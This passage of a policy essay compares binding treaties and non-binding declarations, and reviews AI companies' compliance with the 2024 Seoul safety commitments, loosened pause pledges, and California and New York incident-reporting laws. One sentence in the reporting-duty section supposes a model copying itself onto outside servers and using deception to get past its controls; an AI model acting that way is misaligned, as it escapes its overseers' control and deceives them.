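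The success of trade treaties may also have little to do with their legal form. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in the others' compliance and can bring a claim against one that cheats. A government gains nothing comparable when a distant country treats its own prisoners better. In disarmament, every state has an interest in the others' compliance but needs inspectors to verify it. An agreement on dangerous AI models would resemble disarmament more than trade.

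Two of the review's results bear on the AI summits. The effects tended to shrink as the number of negotiating states grew, though Poirier and Hoffman call this only suggestive. Studies also found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it was ratified or entered into force. This could mean that the negotiation and the public promise influence governments more than the legal duty that follows, which would support the case for political declarations. But it could also mean that governments sign when they were already going to change.

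Hoffman and colleagues studied only treaties, so they cannot show whether non-binding texts do better or worse. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examines a non-binding World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Researchers interviewed informed observers in four wealthy countries eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most said that it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Yet several countries have also failed to comply fully with the same organisation's binding health regulations, according to *Navigating Hurdles*.

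### Binding and non-binding promises on pollution

Environmental agreements allow a closer comparison of binding and non-binding commitments, because governments have sometimes made both about the same pollutant. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff edited fourteen case studies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998). They found high compliance with binding commitments, largely because governments had promised what they already knew they could do. Non-binding commitments were often more ambitious, and in several cases they changed behaviour more.

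The North Sea is the best-known example. Binding conventions had regulated pollution there since the 1970s, but the most reluctant governments slowed every decision. In 1987 ministers promised in a non-binding declaration to cut the nutrients entering vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most countries met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen, much of which came from farms. Governments later wrote parts of the declaration into binding rules.

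In 1988, European governments made two commitments on nitrogen oxides, a cause of acid rain. A binding protocol required its parties to freeze their emissions at 1987 levels, and twelve of them also signed a non-binding declaration that they would cut emissions by about 30 per cent by 1998. Several missed the larger target. Counting broken promises would therefore favour the protocol, even though a country that aimed for 30 per cent and reached 20 did more to protect forests than one that kept its emissions level.

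The twelve countries were also the most eager to reduce pollution, and they might have made deeper cuts without signing anything. Selection can distort this kind of comparison in either direction. Treaties will look better kept if governments save them for easy promises, and declarations will look useless if governments use them for subjects they do not care about. Nobody can assign legal forms at random, so a fair test would need similarly motivated governments to make the same promise in both forms, which they rarely do.

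The North Sea ministers also had advantages that the AI summits lack. They set a numerical target and a deadline, they met again every few years, and monitoring stations could measure how much pollution reached the water.

### What companies did after Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker of their compliance. After the deadline, the tracker rated six of the sixteen original signatories as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short.

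Others complied late or not at all. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. In June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

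The promise to publish a safety framework by a set date was the easiest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the frameworks commit companies to do, scoring all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have closed much of the gap with existing methods.

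The companies had promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, but every one of them scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. They usually used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would pause "as appropriate". Like the governments at Bletchley Park, they used qualifiers to keep the decision for themselves.

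Two companies loosened their wording within a year. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it "would" take certain steps, including notifying law enforcement immediately, but in August it changed "would" to "may". Google DeepMind had written that its safety arguments "will be updated", and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's practice has become stronger or weaker unless it explains the change.

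These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It scores sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against an earlier set of eight commitments, made to the US government in 2023. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have good security that they prefer not to describe. If so, they may have kept the promise, but outsiders cannot verify it, which is a separate failing.

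Companies' own reports do not establish whether they keep their commitments, because outsiders have limited means of checking them. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, for example, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented their frameworks. Binding agreements can have the same weakness. Countries assess themselves every year under the international health regulations, and critics routinely question the reliability of the results, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*.

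### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In it, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

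The argument for Anthropic's change is that a careful company does not improve safety by stopping alone if less careful ones carry on and take the lead. Anthropic also explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. The argument against the change is that the promise was meant for exactly this situation, and that a company that will pause only when it is comfortably ahead has committed to pausing only when it has the least to lose.

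It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its commitments under the Seoul text. The text lets companies change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, which Anthropic did. But the signatories also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. Anthropic seems to have followed the procedure but weakened the substantive commitment. No court or committee has the authority to rule on the matter, and the company can keep rewriting its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions published by May 2025, another four between February and May 2026, and a later version 3.4.

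Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the letter grades in its index with care, but anyone can read the changes of wording. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That criticism of the grades may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

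Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would all do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. They have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Even so, their condition is close to the main argument for a binding agreement, which is that a rule for everyone could solve the problem of companies breaking or dropping voluntary promises because their rivals made none.

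### How loose texts gain force

A non-binding commitment by a company or government may later acquire legal consequences, most quickly through domestic law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The European Union lets developers show that they comply with its AI Act by following a code of practice that also requires such frameworks. Safety frameworks like those the companies volunteered in Seoul therefore have some legal weight in two of their main markets.

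Under California's approach, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A million-dollar fine is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Reporting duties are harder for companies to weaken, because legislators write the deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, the same limit as the invented treaty clause discussed earlier. But if a model copied itself onto outside servers and hurt nobody, the developer would apparently have to report it only if the model had used deception to get past its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Even then, the report would go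 to American authorities, with no duty to warn other countries.

States can also turn a voluntary text into a treaty when an accident makes them readier to accept one. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding guidelines on what governments should report after a release of radioactive material. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout two days later. The guidelines had failed in the first case that mattered, but negotiators used them as a starting text for a binding convention on early notification, which governments adopted that September. The US-China incident channel could likewise provide a basis for a treaty if the two governments first agree on what to report.

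#### The climate opinion of July 2025

Courts can also give force to loose wording. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state.

The International Court of Justice read the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had. Each country chooses its own climate plan, but the Court held that this discretion is limited and that the plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Bodansky had found no duty in Article 4.2 for any single state to carry out its plan. The Court found that the article imposes an obligation of conduct, so each party must pursue measures reasonably capable of achieving what its plan sets out and must meet a stringent standard of due diligence.

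Non-binding texts helped to produce this result. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, but the judges relied on decisions from later climate conferences to treat 1.5°C as the parties' primary goal. Negotiators may have regarded those decisions as political, but a court can use them as evidence of how the parties understand their treaty.

The Court also held that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. An earlier version of this duty appeared in the non-binding Stockholm Declaration of 1972, which said that states are responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. In 1996 the Court recognised a general obligation of this kind as part of international law. In 2025 it added that a state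 can be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence in regulating private companies.

The advisory opinion on climate change does not establish a duty to prevent catastrophic AI risk. An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, and this one concerned a subject on which governments have negotiated treaties and commissioned scientific reports for more than thirty years. But due diligence depends on what a government knew, so a lawyer could use the Bletchley Declaration to show that its signatories knew of the risk. A claimant seeking compensation would still have to prove that the breach caused the damage, as in the 2007 genocide judgment.

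National judges have used non-binding texts to decide what a binding duty requires. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The legal duty came from the European Convention on Human Rights, but the court relied for the figure on scientific reports and on climate conference decisions that did not oblige the Netherlands to reach it.

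Loose agreements can also help governments defend their rules against legal challenges. When Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets before an investment tribunal, Uruguay relied on the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes as of paramount importance to Uruguay's defence. A country that restricted a dangerous AI model might similarly cite the Council of Europe's AI treaty, even though the treaty would not have required the restriction.

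Advocates try to strengthen non-binding texts by interpreting them strictly. In a 2022 political declaration, governments promised to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas "as appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Civilian Protection* argues that this should mean always refraining when a weapon affects a wide area. By November 2025, 88 states had endorsed the declaration, and each can accept or ignore this reading when it writes orders for its own army. Russia and Israel are not among them, so even the strictest reading would not cover the bombing of Ukraine's cities or Gaza.

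### When a soft text takes the place of a treaty

Negotiations over forests are the standard example cited against relying on this kind of progress. Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States and several other rich countries wanted a treaty on forests. Malaysia and other developing countries refused, arguing that the forests were theirs to use. Governments settled for a text titled "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles". In 2000 they gave a new UN forum five years to consider a legal framework, but the result, in 2007, was another non-binding instrument.

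In 2021 more than 140 countries declared in Glasgow that they would halt and reverse forest loss by 2030, but there is still no global forest treaty. In 2024 the world lost a record area of tropical primary forest, according to the World Resources Institute.

A non-binding text can displace a treaty in several ways. It gives governments something to announce, which eases some of the pressure to do more. Hathaway suspected that ratifying human rights treaties had a similar effect. It also creates meetings and reports that occupy the diplomats who would otherwise negotiate a treaty. Opponents of a treaty can also cite the text as proof that the subject is already being dealt with, as campaigners feared would happen with the American declaration on military AI in 2023.

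The claim that the Rio principles prevented a forest treaty is harder to prove. Malaysia and its allies opposed a treaty before the principles existed, and might have blocked it anyway. Governments opened binding conventions on climate and biodiversity for signature at the same summit, so they were not opposed to treaties in general. They failed to agree on a forest treaty because countries with much of the forest would not accept one, and the non-binding principles let the others stop pressing for one without embarrassment.
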